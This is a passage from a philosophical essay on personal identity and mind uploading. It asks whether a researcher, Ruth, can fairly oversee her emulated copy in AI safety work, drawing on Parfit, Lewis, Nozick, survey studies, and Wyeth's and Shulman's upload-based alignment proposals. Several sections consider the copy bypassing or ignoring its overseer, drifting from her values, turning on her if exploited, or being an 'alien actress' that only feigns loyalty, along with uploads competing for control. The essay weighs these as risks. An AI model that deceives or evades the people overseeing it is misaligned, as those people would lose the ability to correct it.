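None of this makes Parfit's argument wrong. He applied it to himself, to try to dread his own death less. If Ruth accepts it, she should also think that her own survival is no better than being destroyed and replicated. If she believes this only about the copy, she is applying the argument only where it suits her. The laboratory therefore learns little from Ruth's claim that the copy has nothing to lose, and would learn more from a philosopher who had never met either of them.

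So the original, Ruth, should not decide whether the copy continues. Neither should the copy, which has even more at stake, or the laboratory, which pays the bills. Someone independent of all three would be a better judge. Ruth could still give evidence, since she knows better than most people what a mind like hers would not want to lose.

As overseer, though, Ruth may have to stop the copy quickly, for instance if it misuses its access to the training machines. She could have the power to pause it but not to erase it. She could abuse that power by pausing the copy when it criticises her paper, so the outside judge should review every pause within a few days. A copy running at five times human speed would lose about a fortnight of thinking in a three-day pause, but it would survive with only this minor setback.

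Ruth might try to avoid the dispute by agreeing in March that the copy will stop in December, but she would again be the only party to the agreement. Read, who raises the same difficulty, contrasts Angier with his rival Borden, who is secretly a pair of twins sharing one public life. Both twins were alive when they made their agreement, and the one who eventually hangs is fairly untroubled, though not indifferent. Ruth's decision in March would be good evidence of what the copy wanted on its first day but weaker evidence of what it wants in December, after almost four years of its own experience, so the laboratory would have to ask it again.

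The copy may cost too much to keep running, regardless of these arguments. The 2026 memo on brain emulation estimated a cost of $40,000 an hour, which comes to about $350 million a year. The copy could have a strong interest in continuing and still have no right to that much of other people's money. If the laboratory ends the copy for this reason, it should say so rather than claim that the copy loses nothing. It should also consider cheaper options, such as storing the copy until running it costs less.

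The cost of running the copy makes Ruth's conflict of interest worse if she benefits from the savings when it is shut down. One day without the copy would save almost a million dollars, enough to hire several colleagues for a year. To reduce the temptation, the laboratory could set aside money for a fixed running period before it makes the copy, and send anything left after an early shutdown to a project that doesn't involve Ruth. It would also need to guarantee her salary whether or not the copy keeps running, so that she has no reason to keep it running just to keep her job.

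## Who inherits the shared past: three theories and an experiment

Even if the laboratory keeps the copy running for years, Ruth and the copy still have to settle who owns what from before March. Ruth had a reputation, a mortgage, the 2019 paper and a promise to review a colleague's book, and the copy remembers acquiring all of them. Some of this will be settled in practice, since the bank will keep writing to Ruth, who lives in the house. But it is much less obvious who should get the credit if the 2019 paper wins a prize, or the blame if somebody finds that its author left out awkward results.

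*Putting your money where your self is* (Woike, Collard and Hood, 2020) recounts an older dispute over one person's past. Arnaud du Tilh lived as Martin Guerre for three years, with Guerre's wife, children and property, until the real Guerre came back from the war and faced him in court. Du Tilh was hanged in September 1560. The judges only had to work out which man was lying. Ruth and the copy both sincerely say they remember writing the paper, so a court couldn't settle their dispute by exposing a liar.

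### Neither, both, or the closest

Philosophers generally treat identity as transitive, meaning that if a is the same person as b, and b is the same person as c, then a is the same person as c. If the Ruth of 2019 is the same person as both the woman in the office and the copy, then the woman and the copy are the same person. But they can argue with each other, so they are plainly two people. Parfit, David Lewis and Robert Nozick each proposed a different solution to this contradiction.

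In a 1976 reply to Lewis, Parfit counts three people in a division, one before it and two after. On this count, nobody now alive wrote the 2019 paper. Ruth and the copy would be more like an author's heirs, who can collect the royalties but can't say they wrote the books. This is an odd conclusion about Ruth, who has only been scanned, and Parfit probably wouldn't have drawn it, because he gave this answer for My Division, where neither patient has the better claim.

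Lewis holds that there were two people all along. He thinks of a person as a series of stages over time, joined by mental continuity. *Utility Monsters for the Fission Age* defines a person more exactly as a collection of stages, each linked to all the others in the way that matters for survival, which is not part of any larger collection of that kind. Ruth's life up to March and her life since form one such collection, and the same life up to March and the copy's life since form another. They overlap until March, as two railway lines can share a track as far as a junction. Lewis still lets us say there was one person in the room, because we may count people who haven't yet parted as one. But on his view both of them wrote the paper, signed the mortgage and promised to review the book.

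On this view, the copy could not escape the promises Ruth made in March by saying that somebody else made them. Those promises would still not be an agreement between Ruth and the copy, since people who share every thought can't bargain with each other.

Lewis wanted to say that mental continuity and identity are both what matters in survival. Parfit replied that Lewis must choose between them, because a person could divide. Lewis's two people, C1 and C2, share a stage S before the split. C1 consists of S and Ruth's life since March (S1), and C2 consists of S and the copy's life since March (S2). Before the split, C1's present stage is S, which is mentally continuous with S2. The copy's future is therefore part of what matters in C1's survival if mental continuity is what matters, but not if identity is, because S2 isn't part of C1. Lewis could answer that S and S2 belong to the same person,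 but that person is C2, and Parfit was asking about C1.

The objection looks sound, but it concerns what someone should hope for before dividing, so it doesn't count against the claim that both people wrote the 2019 paper.

Parfit also found it strange to count an ordinary person as two because of something that will happen later, and compared it to claiming that East and West Germany were different nations even before 1945. *Utility Monsters for the Fission Age* develops this into a problem about fairness. Six people are about to share a pie when one mentions that she will divide into a hundred people next week. If the group wants the greatest total wellbeing and counts people in Lewis's way, the other five should give her their slices. They would lose 160 units of enjoyment between them, while a hundred overlapping people would gain 3,100. A laboratory that shared out its computing time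 on this principle would favour whoever had booked the most copies. Lewis's view produces this result only with other assumptions, and someone could avoid it by adding up the wellbeing of stages instead of people.

In Nozick's theory, at most one of the two can be Ruth. As Woike and colleagues explain it, a continuer is anyone after a split who has some claim to be the earlier person. If no continuer is close enough, the earlier person is gone. If one is close enough and clearly closer than any rival, that one is the earlier person. If two tie for closest, neither is. Closeness combines several kinds of continuity, such as body, memory and character, each with its own weight.

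The outcome then depends almost entirely on the weights. Ruth and the copy start out equal in memory and character, but only Ruth has the original body. If the body counts for enough, she is Ruth Tamm, and the copy is a new person with no claim to the paper and no share of the mortgage. If it counts for nothing, they tie, and Nozick agrees with Parfit that neither is the earlier person. Nozick thought that no single set of weights is correct and that each person's own weighting helps determine who that person will be. This is a problem after the split, because Ruth then has a reason to give the body more weight and the copy has a reason to give it less. The laboratory could ask Ruth to write down her weights in March, though she may already favour her own body.

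Another uncomfortable result of Nozick's rule is that if Ruth dies, the copy seems to become Ruth Tamm, author of the 2019 paper, without any change in its own mind. It no longer has a rival, so it only has to still be close enough to the Ruth of March. In *Fission, Self-Interest and Commonsense Ethics*, Noonan (2023) discusses Bernard Williams's principle that whether a later person is an earlier one can depend only on those two and the relations between them. Nozick's rule violates this principle, which Lewis's view respects. A laboratory that adopted Nozick's rule would also let the copy gain its overseer's name and reputation if she died.

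David Braddon-Mitchell and Caroline West give attitudes a larger role in determining identity than Nozick does. *Utility Monsters for the Fission Age* describes their version of Lewis's view, in which a society's practices, such as passing on property and punishing people for earlier misdeeds, also help determine which later stages belong to a person. If they are right, the laboratory can't first find out who Ruth is and then hand over the prize, because handing over the prize is part of what makes someone Ruth. The laboratory would then have considerable power over who counts as Ruth, even though, as an employer, it has its own reasons to prefer one claimant.

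### Whether the upload has an equal claim

Wiley (2023), in *Nondestructive Mind Uploading and the Stream of Consciousness*, argues that a common reason for calling an upload only a copy is circular. People usually say that if you upload your mind without harming your brain, you will still be looking out of the same eyes afterwards. Here "you" already refers to the person in the old body. The person in the new one would report that the procedure had worked and that they had woken up somewhere else. Many people would likewise say that Ruth is obviously the one who got up from the scanner, because she felt herself stay where she was, but this assumes the answer by counting only the report from the old body.

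Wiley also doubts that the feeling of staying put is evidence of anything. A child who falls asleep in the car and wakes up indoors is still the same person. A virtual-reality headset can make someone who is awake feel that they are elsewhere or in another body. So a person can survive an apparent jump in location, and the absence of a jump doesn't prove that they have survived. For Wiley, a person is a pattern that more than one body can carry. On this view, uploading is like cell division, which produces two cells of equal descent rather than an original and a copy.

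This is a good argument against one reason for preferring Ruth, but there are other reasons. Someone who agrees with Unger that the brain's survival matters isn't relying on how the scan felt, and it would take a separate argument to persuade them that people are patterns. If Wiley is right, though, Ruth and the copy inherit the past equally. Ruth might still be the better overseer, but the laboratory could not appoint her on the grounds that she is the real one.

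### Dividing the money

Since Nozick leaves the weights to each individual, Woike and colleagues surveyed many people. In their first study, American workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks, imagined an accident during a journey through hyperspace. Two people would come out at the other end, and the traveller would "no longer exist" in their present state. The traveller's body, psychology, memory, friends and possessions would each go to one of the two, while the other got the equivalent from a random person of the same age and gender. This makes 2⁵, or 32, combinations, and each of the 704 participants saw one of them. They had to divide $100,000 of compensation between the two continuers before the split.

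Participants gave more money to the continuer who would have their psychology and to the one who would have their memory, and the two effects were about the same size. Body, friends and possessions made no significant difference. The most common choice was an equal split, and when psychology and memory went to different continuers, more than half of the participants divided the money roughly equally.

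An equal split could mean that someone identified with both continuers, or with neither, or wanted to be fair. Another 87 participants said they were trying to make up for losses, although the instructions didn't ask for this. They may have sent money to whoever had lost the original body, which would hide any preference for the person who kept it.

The second study removed the option of sharing. A distant relative had left the traveller an estate that nobody could divide or sell, and 821 new participants had to name one continuer as the heir. Moving the memory from one continuer to the other multiplied the second's odds of inheriting by 9.5, and moving the psychology multiplied them by 3.7. The body now had an effect too, multiplying the odds by 1.6, and friends multiplied them by 1.5. Possessions still made no significant difference. Participants found the choice hardest when memory and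 psychology had gone to different people. They also rated jobs and professional roles as fairly unimportant to identity, so Ruth's post at the laboratory probably won't persuade many people that she is the real Ruth Tamm.

Woike and colleagues report that many participants identified with both continuers, which violates transitivity. They give average ratings on a sliding scale and don't count these participants, but say that in the first study they were numerous, though not a majority. Participants were sharply divided over the statement that they would be two people. Some agreed strongly, but more disagreed strongly, and the average leaned towards disagreement. In the second study, average agreement was 3.52 for the continuer with whom a participant identified more and 1.18 for the other.

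People react differently to exact duplicates. *Personal Identity and Persisting as Many*, by Weaver and Turri, reports six experiments. In the first, a man called Derek presses the button of a teletransporter on Earth. One figure steps out on Venus and hugs his wife, and another steps out on Mars and hugs his mother. Of the 50 people who read this version, 70% said the best description was that Derek hugged both women, though only 56% then placed him on both planets. In the other experiments, between 70% and 80% of the people who read about a double Derek gave the corresponding answer, even when the two figures spent a week apart, and when one gained five pounds while the other lost five.

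This is the best evidence that ordinary people could accept something like Lewis's or Wiley's view of Ruth. But five pounds is a small difference compared with a disagreement about the 2019 paper. The two Dereks in the later stories mostly fetch a shirt and a pair of trousers, and have nothing to quarrel about.

### When the original is still there

None of these people had to choose between an intact original and an exact copy. Woike's continuers were mixtures of the traveller and a stranger, and Derek leaves an empty house behind on Earth. Woike's money was also imaginary, and the friends and possessions were already assigned in the story, so nobody had to compete for them. Ruth and the copy do have to compete, for a reputation they both remember earning.

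De Freitas and Rips (2024), in *Is Personal Identity Intransitive?*, tested a case much closer to hers. They asked 84 people to imagine that scientists had made a perfect copy of them and that the original was still alive. At the end, 87% said the original was them, 13% said both were, and nobody chose only the copy. Other participants read a description of waking up as the copy, looking back at the old body and no longer feeling that they were in it. Across versions where the original was alive and versions where it was dead, this description raised the share who chose the copy from 6% to 33%.

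So Wiley seems to be right that a lot depends on whose experience the story follows. A prize committee that hears about the copying only from Ruth will probably side with her, so it should hear from the copy before it decides.

De Freitas and Rips also doubt that people who answer "both" really think of one person as two. In their version of the Derek story, which again leaves no original behind, 62% said that both figures were Derek. When they asked other participants who could get into bed with Derek's wife, 57% still said both. The drop is small, and "both" remained the most common answer. A better reason for doubt is that only 26% of people who imagined arriving in two houses at once said they had pictured two consciousnesses. The others pictured a single consciousness that flipped between the scenes, merged them or watched them side by side. Participants who answered "both" may therefore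 have meant that they could imagine being each figure in turn.

Ruth's body is most of what she has that the copy lacks, so it matters to her that the body had no effect on how participants allocated money in Woike's first study. If she tells the prize committee that the paper is hers because her hands typed it, many people may not find that very convincing, because they care more about memory and psychology, which the copy also has.

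The body may still matter despite the null result. Equal splits and attempts at compensation could have hidden a small effect, and one did appear in the second study. Participants were also weighing the body against memory and psychology. In Ruth's case those are equal, so the body might only have to break a tie. By a rough calculation, if memory and psychology cancel out in the second study's results, the continuer with the body, friends and possessions would inherit about 62% of the time. That is well below the 87% in De Freitas and Rips's test, though they asked who "you" were, not who should inherit. Perhaps people side with an original because she has been there all along, and care less about the body itself.

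Ruth would therefore do better to appeal to her unbroken history than to her hands. Even if the committee accepts that argument about who she is, it still won't know whether she can judge the copy's work fairly.

### Blame and reward for earlier deeds

Ruth and the copy could agree to split royalties, but blame is harder to divide. Suppose that in 2018 Ruth left out results that would have weakened her paper, and both of them remember doing it.

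Most people think that only the person who did something deserves punishment or reward for it. Noonan calls this the principle of the moral necessity of agency. *Does Division Multiply Desert?* tests it with a narrator who divides into two successors, Lefty and Righty, a week after doing something that may deserve punishment. If the principle is true, we can't say whether to punish either successor until we know whether that successor is the narrator.

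If neither successor is the earlier person, neither deserves punishment or a prize for what that person did. Noonan imagines a society in which people often choose to divide and don't especially care about their own continued existence. The principle of punishing only the person who did the deed would be useless there, because anyone in trouble could escape by dividing. Noonan concludes that followers of Parfit have to treat the principle as a rule of thumb that works only while nobody divides. On Lewis's view the principle survives, because both successors did the deed. Under Nozick's rule the closest continuer is to blame, so Ruth would probably take the blame alone, even though the copy would also remember doing it.

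Jacob Ross argues in *Divided we fall* (2014) that Lewis's view also clashes with ordinary ethics. His puzzles concern self-interest instead of blame. In one that Noonan discusses, Clive has known nothing but pain and must choose between two operations. One leaves a single survivor, who will suffer ten more years of torture. The other divides Clive, and a coin toss decides which successor suffers for ten years and which for nine. Division seems only to add a second victim, so Clive has no good reason to choose it. But if Clive is certain to be one of the two successors, he can apparently expect an average of nine and a half years of torture instead of ten, which gives him a selfish reason to divide.

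Noonan replies that on Lewis's view there is no single Clive who can expect nine and a half years. If the division is going to happen, two people are already present, and neither can tell himself apart from the other. They can think only that "one of us will suffer for ten years and one for nine." Each man can think "I" about himself alone only after the operation. Ross also argues that, even after the operation, the successor with the shorter sentence has no selfish reason to be glad of the division. Noonan disagrees, because without the division that man would have suffered for ten years.

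The reply seems to answer Ross, and it keeps the rule that only those who did something deserve blame for it. But it also means that someone about to divide cannot think "I" in the ordinary way. When Ruth thinks in March, "I will own up if anyone asks about the 2018 results", she doesn't mean any one person. Noonan admits that many philosophers doubt the metaphysics, and he defends only its ethical consequences.

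Lewis's verdict is probably the most useful of the three for the laboratory, because a researcher could not clear her record by being scanned, and her copy would not start with a clean one. But punishing both equally would be difficult. A two-year ban on publishing would last ten years for a copy running at five times human speed. The copy's share of the blame might also fade sooner. Woike and colleagues mention evidence that people think wrongdoers deserve less punishment as time passes, partly because they have become less connected to the person who did the deed. The copy has experienced more time than Ruth since March, so this would apply more strongly to the copy, and would also weaken its claim to a prize.

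Before anyone can assign blame, someone has to establish what happened in 2018. Suppose the copy admits leaving out the results, but Ruth says she doesn't remember doing so. As validator, she could protect her name by reporting, perhaps sincerely, that the copy's memory is false. The copy would then look defective as well as wrong. The laboratory should compare the copy's account with the 2018 data files before questioning Ruth.

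## A safety plan that relies on the copy caring about its original

The laboratory would need fewer outside judges and record checks if Ruth and the copy cared enough about each other. In *Alignment as uploading with more steps*, Wyeth (2025) expects a typical copy to care at least a little about its original and some copies to care a great deal, and bases a plan for safe AI on this.

Wyeth, a doctoral student in computer science at the University of Waterloo, starts by asking how anyone could trust an AI much more intelligent than they are. It seems they could trust a sped-up emulation of themselves, because it would be more capable than they are but still want nearly everything they want. Wyeth suspects this is essentially the only way, and that any AI that truly served one person would have an emulation of that person at its core. Nobody can yet scan a brain well enough to emulate it,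 so the plan is to train a new AI to imitate one person, partly using recordings from that person's brain, until the imitation amounts to an emulation.

### A little care, or near-perfect alignment

Weak upload sufficiency is Wyeth's name for the claim that a typical emulation cares "at least a little bit" about its original. If an emulation had a comfortable virtual home and secure hardware, and became so powerful that nobody could oppose it, Wyeth expects it would give its original protections and privileges that improve her life, and would never agree to let anyone take her apart for raw materials. Wyeth is confident of this but offers little argument for it, having never seen a solid argument against it.

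Strong upload sufficiency is the claim that an emulation and its original can be almost perfectly aligned. In the most demanding version, the emulation would act only on what the original wanted before the upload, even if she wanted only her own good and gave no special weight to the emulation's good. Wyeth thinks this is approximately true of some people and false of others.

If the laboratory wants to rely on affection to keep the copy under Ruth's oversight, it needs something close to the strong claim. The weak claim would give it much less. In Wyeth's example, the emulation decides what is good for its original. Ruth's copy could protect her for the rest of her life and still ignore her ruling about the training machines, as grown children may look after a parent without taking orders from her.

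Wyeth's reasons are mostly personal. Wyeth cares about future versions of Wyeth about equally, whatever they run on, and thinks a split would hardly change this. Wyeth expects the emulation to feel sentimental about its original, and the original to be "rooting for" the more competent emulation. Both would still want to protect the same family and friends and to save the world from catastrophe. Wyeth half-seriously practises for the situation by not squashing bugs.

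This is some evidence about Wyeth, though nobody has tested it, and weaker evidence about anyone else. Ruth might sincerely say the same in March, but she would be predicting how two people will feel after something that has never happened to anyone, when one can overrule the other.

Wyeth also concedes that torture could probably turn almost any emulation against its original, and that an emulation running ten thousand times faster than everything around it might go insane. If an original forced an emulation to work constantly for no reward, it might try to break out and steal the original's life, which Wyeth points out would be the emulation's own life too. Wyeth promises not to exploit an emulation, but Ruth can't make that promise for the laboratory, which sets the copy's hours and needs somebody to read ten thousand transcripts.

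The plan has a further weakness because its copy is made by training a network, not by scanning a brain. A network trained to predict Ruth might contain something cleverer than Ruth that is only playing her, which Eliezer Yudkowsky compares to an alien actress. Its affection for her would then be part of the act. Wyeth accepts the argument but thinks good training could avoid the problem. The network would first get detailed recordings of the person's brain, which make the next action easy to predict. It would then get older and older recordings, so that it could not simply read off a decision the person had already made.

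### The copied egoist

Even a perfect copy can want something different from its original, because some wishes contain the word "me". Armstrong (2011), in *Anthropic decision theory for self-locating beliefs*, imagines two nationalists who both believe in "my country right or wrong". If they live in different countries, this shared belief can put them on opposite sides of a war. A commenter on Wei Dai's post *Where do selfish values come from?* compares such wishes to a memory address, which points to different data when it is moved to another computer. If Ruth wishes that "I" should prove the theorem, her copy will inherit that wish but want to prove the theorem itself, rather than have Ruth prove it.

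The same comments include an example in which this becomes a conflict. An egoist, who cares only about their own pleasure, is about to be copied. Afterward, one of the two people will have to choose between one unit of pleasure for themselves and two units for the other.

Before the copying, the egoist has no reason to favour either of the two people, and hopes the chooser will give the other person two units of pleasure instead of keeping one. If the egoist treats the copying as an even chance of waking up as either person, giving the two units is worth ½ × 2 = 1 unit, and keeping the one is worth ½ × 1 = ½ a unit. Afterwards, the chooser knows which person they are. Two units for somebody else are worth nothing to an egoist, so the chooser keeps the one. The chooser is exactly as selfish as the egoist was, but the two people end up with half the pleasure they could have had.

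A little care would not prevent this. A chooser who values the other person's pleasure at a fraction k of their own will give up one unit so that the other gets two only if 2k is more than 1, which means k must be more than a half. A copy that cared about Ruth a tenth as much as it cared about itself would satisfy Wyeth's weak claim and still take the one unit. It would give up that unit only if she stood to gain more than ten.

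Dai describes three ways to design a selfish agent. The agent could value only what it perceives. It could contain a fixed, detailed description of one individual and value what happens to that individual. Or it could start by caring about everyone and, with each observation, stop caring about anyone who has not observed the same thing. An agent of this third kind would stop caring about its double almost as soon as the two observed different things.

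The fixed description would suit the laboratory best. If it picked out the woman with Ruth's body, the copy would keep serving her after the split, much as the strong claim requires. But, as Dai notes, people are not born with detailed descriptions of themselves in their brains, so a faithful copy of Ruth probably would not have one either.

### The same choice with a proof as the prize

Ruth wants the theorem to help people detect deception, whoever proves it, so she isn't an egoist. Suppose that by June the copy has a proof that covers some of the tests she had in mind, and Ruth has separately found an idea that would extend it to all of them. The copy can publish this narrow proof at once as sole author, or hand it to Ruth, who will finish the broad proof and publish it as sole author. Suppose also that each of them values the existence of the narrow proof at 4, the existence of the broad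 proof at 5, and being the sole author at 3.

| | The copy publishes the narrow proof | Ruth publishes the broad proof |
|---|---|---|
| Value to the copy | 4 + 3 = 7 | 5 |
| Value to Ruth | 4 | 5 + 3 = 8 |
| Total | 11 | 13 |

In March, Ruth does not know which of the two will face this choice, and if she cares equally about both, she prefers the broad proof by 13 to 11. In June, the copy prefers the narrow one by 7 to 5, and the laboratory gets the worse theorem. The copy still wants a good theorem, but the improvement is worth only 1 to it, while authorship is worth 3. Sharing the credit equally for the broad proof would bring the copy up to 6.5, which is still less than 7. If neither of them valued authorship, they would agree in June as they would have in March.

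Caring about Ruth would help if the copy cared enough. If it valued her authorship at a fraction k of its own, handing over the proof would be worth 5 + 3k to the copy. This is more than 7 only if k is above two thirds.

Ruth could face a similar choice as overseer. If the copy finishes the broad proof first, she can accept it, or she can keep finding small faults, which she might even believe are real, while she completes her own version. Doing so would delay the laboratory by a few months and may win her the authorship.

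### Whose copies would clash with them

Wyeth admits to having indexical wishes. "I want to solve math problems for the next ten thousand years," Wyeth writes, and adds that it would not be enough for somebody else to solve them. The plan works only if it is possible to "re-center" such wishes on the emulation, and Wyeth concedes that this can fail when a person's values are highly indexical. This is a particular problem when the original is still alive and has the same wishes about herself.

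Wyeth's own wish is fairly unlikely to cause conflict with a copy, because two people can both spend ten thousand years on mathematics if the problems last. Conflict comes from wishes that only one person can satisfy, such as Ruth's. So Wyeth may be right to expect a friendly copy, but that gives little reason to expect the same from the copy of somebody who wants a particular prize.

A mathematician who loves the work and cares little about awards would probably get on well with a copy. So would an engineer who wants a good test for deception in use by next year and doesn't mind who invents it. People like Ruth, who have staked their careers on one result or one subject, are the most likely to clash with a copy, and they include many of the eminent scientists a laboratory would most naturally want to copy.

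The laboratory could look at how candidates behaved when a rival beat them to a result, or at whether they have ever given away a good unpublished idea. That would be better evidence than asking them how much they care about credit, because anyone who wants the laboratory to choose them will know which answer to give.

One commenter asked Wyeth about people who want to be powerful or clever themselves and would not be satisfied if a copy were. Wyeth's reply did not address this point. Later in the exchange, Wyeth admitted having no guarantee of being among the first people uploaded, but added, "I will fight to make it happen." That wish is understandable, but somebody with impartial values would care only that the first uploads were good people.

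Armstrong describes an agent who has no indexical wishes and puts a single cause above their own life and pleasure. Copies of such a person would have no reason to compete over credit. Wyeth discusses a real-world approximation, the completely selfless altruist, and says that emulating the altruist's equally selfless friends might work just as well. If so, the laboratory has less need for the original to oversee the copy. A colleague who shares the cause could decide which results to accept, though Ruth would still be better able to judge whether the copy thinks like her.

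Impartial values don't guarantee obedience either. Wyeth suspects that even committed altruists would each build a slightly different ideal world. If an altruistic copy became convinced that Ruth was about to approve a dangerous model, it would have an unselfish reason to bypass her. The copy might be right, but if it bypassed her, the laboratory would have no overseer.

### Growing apart

The copy may also stop caring about what Ruth cares about. Wyeth expects an emulation to drift from its original's state of mind unless somebody prevents it, and says the emulation would have to keep studying the original just to understand her goals. Wyeth suspects that under most conditions near-perfect alignment eventually decays to the weaker sort, or to something worse. Another commenter points out that keeping a model matched to a living person's current state of mind would be hard unless the person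 wore sensors all the time.

The first commenter to raise drift said their own values had changed over the past ten years, so a much faster copy would diverge quickly. At the ten-thousandfold speed Wyeth mentions, Ruth's copy would live through ten years in about nine hours.

Wyeth answered that people usually endorse the ways their values change, and that it is hard to imagine hating one's past self enough to kill them. Wyeth feels protective towards the Wyeth of ten or fifteen years ago. The commenter objected that people naturally approve of their present values, since those are the values they judge by, and that only about 10 per cent of the apparent agreement is real consistency. Wyeth replied, "Skill issue, past me endorses current me." The commenter then suggested that a four-year-old Wyeth would want the adult to buy more candy and toys. Wyeth recalled wanting to play with swords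 at that age, and still wants to, but added that adults change much less than children. The commenter agreed that preferences become more stable with age but thought they still changed over decades.

The commenter seems right that approving of one's own changes proves little. Neither of them mentions that Ruth in November isn't the copy's past self, because she too has changed since March. It is easy to feel tender towards a past self, who can't take your job or switch you off. Ruth can do both, so the copy's feelings about who she was in March are a poor guide to how it will treat her in November.

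Still, Wyeth may be right about the weak claim. Two people with a shared childhood and career could disagree about nearly everything and still not want each other dead, as is usually the case with siblings.

### Promises and better motives

The egoist could foresee what the chooser will do and, according to the comment that introduced the example, would want to become a different kind of agent before the copying. A promise would be a less drastic remedy. Armstrong assumes that an agent can commit their future self to a decision unless the future self has forgotten the commitment or has different preferences. The copy remembers everything Ruth promised in March, but its wishes about "me" now concern somebody else. Its preferences therefore differ from hers, and Armstrong's assumption does not cover it. Parfit's quasi-intentions are unreliable here for the same reason.

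Armstrong also lists ways to enforce a commitment, such as a public declaration or money that a third party releases only on certain conditions. In March, Ruth could enforce the plan for joint publication by arranging with the journals in her field that any proof of the theorem will carry both names. The copy could then no longer get sole authorship, which it valued at 3. With half the credit, the narrow proof would be worth 5.5 to it and the broad one 6.5, so it would choose the broad one, as Ruth wanted in March, even if it didn't care about her at all.

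However, under this rule Ruth would be a co-author of any proof she accepted, which gives her a reason to accept it, so somebody else would have to check the mathematics.

Some people think a rational person would not need such arrangements. In *UDT shows that decision theory is more puzzling than ever*, Dai lists the instability of indexical values as an open problem, since an agent that has them would want to change them. A commenter replies that it is always sensible to commit in advance to caring about your copies, and that failing to do so is irrational. The commenter compares this failure to the way people's preferences shift as a reward gets closer, as when someone resolves on Monday to save Friday's pay and then spends it on Friday.

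This is good advice for Ruth in March, when she still has a stake in both futures. It is much less persuasive to the copy in June, which would have to give up something it wants for nothing in return. The commenter also allows that human psychology may really involve such disagreements, in which case a copy of a human could have them too.

Dai suggests that people who notice their concern narrowing might regard this as a mistake and return to their earlier values. The copy could decide to keep caring about both of them, as Ruth did in March. Some people might manage this, especially if they had thought about it beforehand. But Ruth would have to do the same, and the laboratory could not easily tell whether either had done so.

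### Loyalty to a group of copies

*Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms* (Shulman, 2010) proposes a more drastic solution: a superorganism, meaning a group of related emulations whose members are ready to sacrifice themselves for shared aims. The group might save a worker's state at the most productive moment of the day, start a fresh copy from it for every short job, and delete the copy afterward. Shulman estimates that this could multiply output several times on tasks that take less than an hour.

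To ensure a copy was loyal, its makers would test it exhaustively, put it in staged situations and look directly at how its software behaves. They would then make as many copies as they liked from the saved state that passed. The copies would agree to be deleted after a limited time, before their values could drift. Shulman thinks some people alive today might accept these terms, either because they agree with Parfit about survival or because they would die for a cause, as soldiers do.

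Shulman also argues that even a selfish founder would want a loyal group. Suppose A cares only about her own future selves, is about to create B and C, and cares equally about both. She will probably get most of what she wants if B and C care equally about each other. In the egoist's example, a chooser who valued both people equally would pick the two units, so the egoist would gladly change the chooser's motives in advance if anyone knew how.

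This could work well for the transcripts, since fresh copies of Ruth could each read for an hour and stop before they got bored. It would not work for the proof. Ruth has spent six years on it, and a copy reset to its March state every week would have to learn the previous copy's discoveries from notes. If the laboratory let one copy run long enough to make real progress, that copy would also have time to drift.

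Ruth also has no obvious place in the group. The laboratory can't restart her from March or test her in a thousand staged situations, and her loyalty may fade while the copies' stays fixed. The copies would be loyal to the group's aims, which need not include deferring to her. If a thousand of them agreed about the 2019 paper, they would be harder to overrule than one. If the laboratory had altered their motives to make them loyal, Ruth, as validator, might have to report that they no longer thought as she did.

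In *Shulman On Superorgs*, Hanson replies that shared values are harder to maintain and have more drawbacks than Shulman supposes. Members of a small team often share values, but members of a nation do so much less, and copies that adapt to different jobs may develop different values. Detecting and removing these differences could take substantial resources. A group that keeps returning to one saved state would also innovate less, because nobody may know how to merge what its members have learned. Evolution and culture have long shaped people to work in loyal teams, so pushing human minds further in that direction might weaken other traits, such as mental agility.

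Hanson's argument about scale is mainly an objection to the idea that superorganisms would come to run the world. It is a weak objection to relying on one copy that shares Ruth's values, since she and the copy are a team of only two. The point about agility is more worrying for a laboratory, which needs researchers who notice what everyone else has missed. A mind selected for loyalty may be less willing to say that its original's most famous paper is wrong.

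Hanson thinks property rights, contracts and trade could provide most of the benefits instead. A copy could agree, before it exists, to start with certain resources and to end when it can no longer cover its costs. Like Ruth's promises in March, this agreement would have only one party at first, but an outsider can enforce a contract whether or not the copy feels bound by it. The arrangement with the journals works the same way, though no contract can make Ruth read the copy's proof with an open mind.

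### Differences of power

Even a copy that was fond of its original might behave differently once it no longer needed the original, and the original might do the same once it no longer needed the copy. One of Wyeth's commenters feared that people would run emulations on private servers and do whatever they liked to them undetected. The commenter argued that great differences of power have always led to abuse, and that uploading would create greater ones than ever. Wyeth replied that nobody can predict what a world of emulations would be like, that people would put a huge amount of thought into planning for it as the technology approached, and that the aim is to be among the early emulations and shape the rules.

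This doesn't really answer the worry, because the people who write the early rules would also have the most power to abuse. The danger is more immediate for Ruth's copy, since the laboratory owns the server. Wyeth's concession about exploited emulations suggests that an outsider should be able to inspect how the laboratory treats the copy, both for the copy's sake and because mistreatment could turn it against Ruth.

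Another commenter worried about copying bad people. Wyeth proposed emulating more than ten people, so that the decent ones could band together and enforce norms against the rest. In a laboratory, copies of different researchers could also check each other's work with less at stake, because they would not all remember writing the same paper or all want to be the one who proves the same theorem.

The post *3. Uploading*, from a series on AI and ethics, is much more pessimistic. It argues that uploads would be no better aligned with each other than people are, and that they would compete until the one that improved itself fastest took control. It also proposes that an original and all their copies should share one vote. This may be fair to everyone else, but it would give Ruth and her copy another thing to divide. On this view, only a trustworthy AI more intelligent than any upload could keep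 order, so people would have to solve the alignment problem before uploading anyone.

If that argument is right, an emulated researcher would arrive too late to help with the problem. But the argument seems too pessimistic about a single, expensive copy that thinks only a few times as fast as Ruth, because the laboratory can still cut the power. It is stronger against a cheap imitation that anyone could run on thousands of machines. Wyeth's plan to train a copy on data from a person could produce such an imitation.

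## A language model of Daniel Dennett and the question of who speaks for a person

In *Creating a Large Language Model of a Philosopher*, Eric Schwitzgebel, David Schwitzgebel and Anna Strasser (2023) trained a language model on the works of Daniel Dennett, an American philosopher who wrote about consciousness and about what it takes to have beliefs, and tested whether people could tell its answers from his. Nobody involved thought the model had copied his mind. "We didn't create another Daniel Dennett," Eric Schwitzgebel said in Vice's *In Experiment, AI Successfully Impersonates Famous Philosopher*. But Dennett publicly did a small version of the job the laboratory has in mind for Ruth Tamm, reading words he had not written and giving an opinion on whether they could have been his.

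### Telling Dennett from the model

In *How far can we get in creating a digital replica* (2022), Strasser, Crosby and Schwitzgebel trained GPT-3 further on 15 of Dennett's books and 269 of his articles. OpenAI had released GPT-3 in 2020, already trained on a huge amount of ordinary text. The researchers removed headers, footnotes and bibliographies from Dennett's texts by hand, because a model that produced page headers would be easy to recognize as a model. They then cut the remaining text into passages of up to about 750 words.

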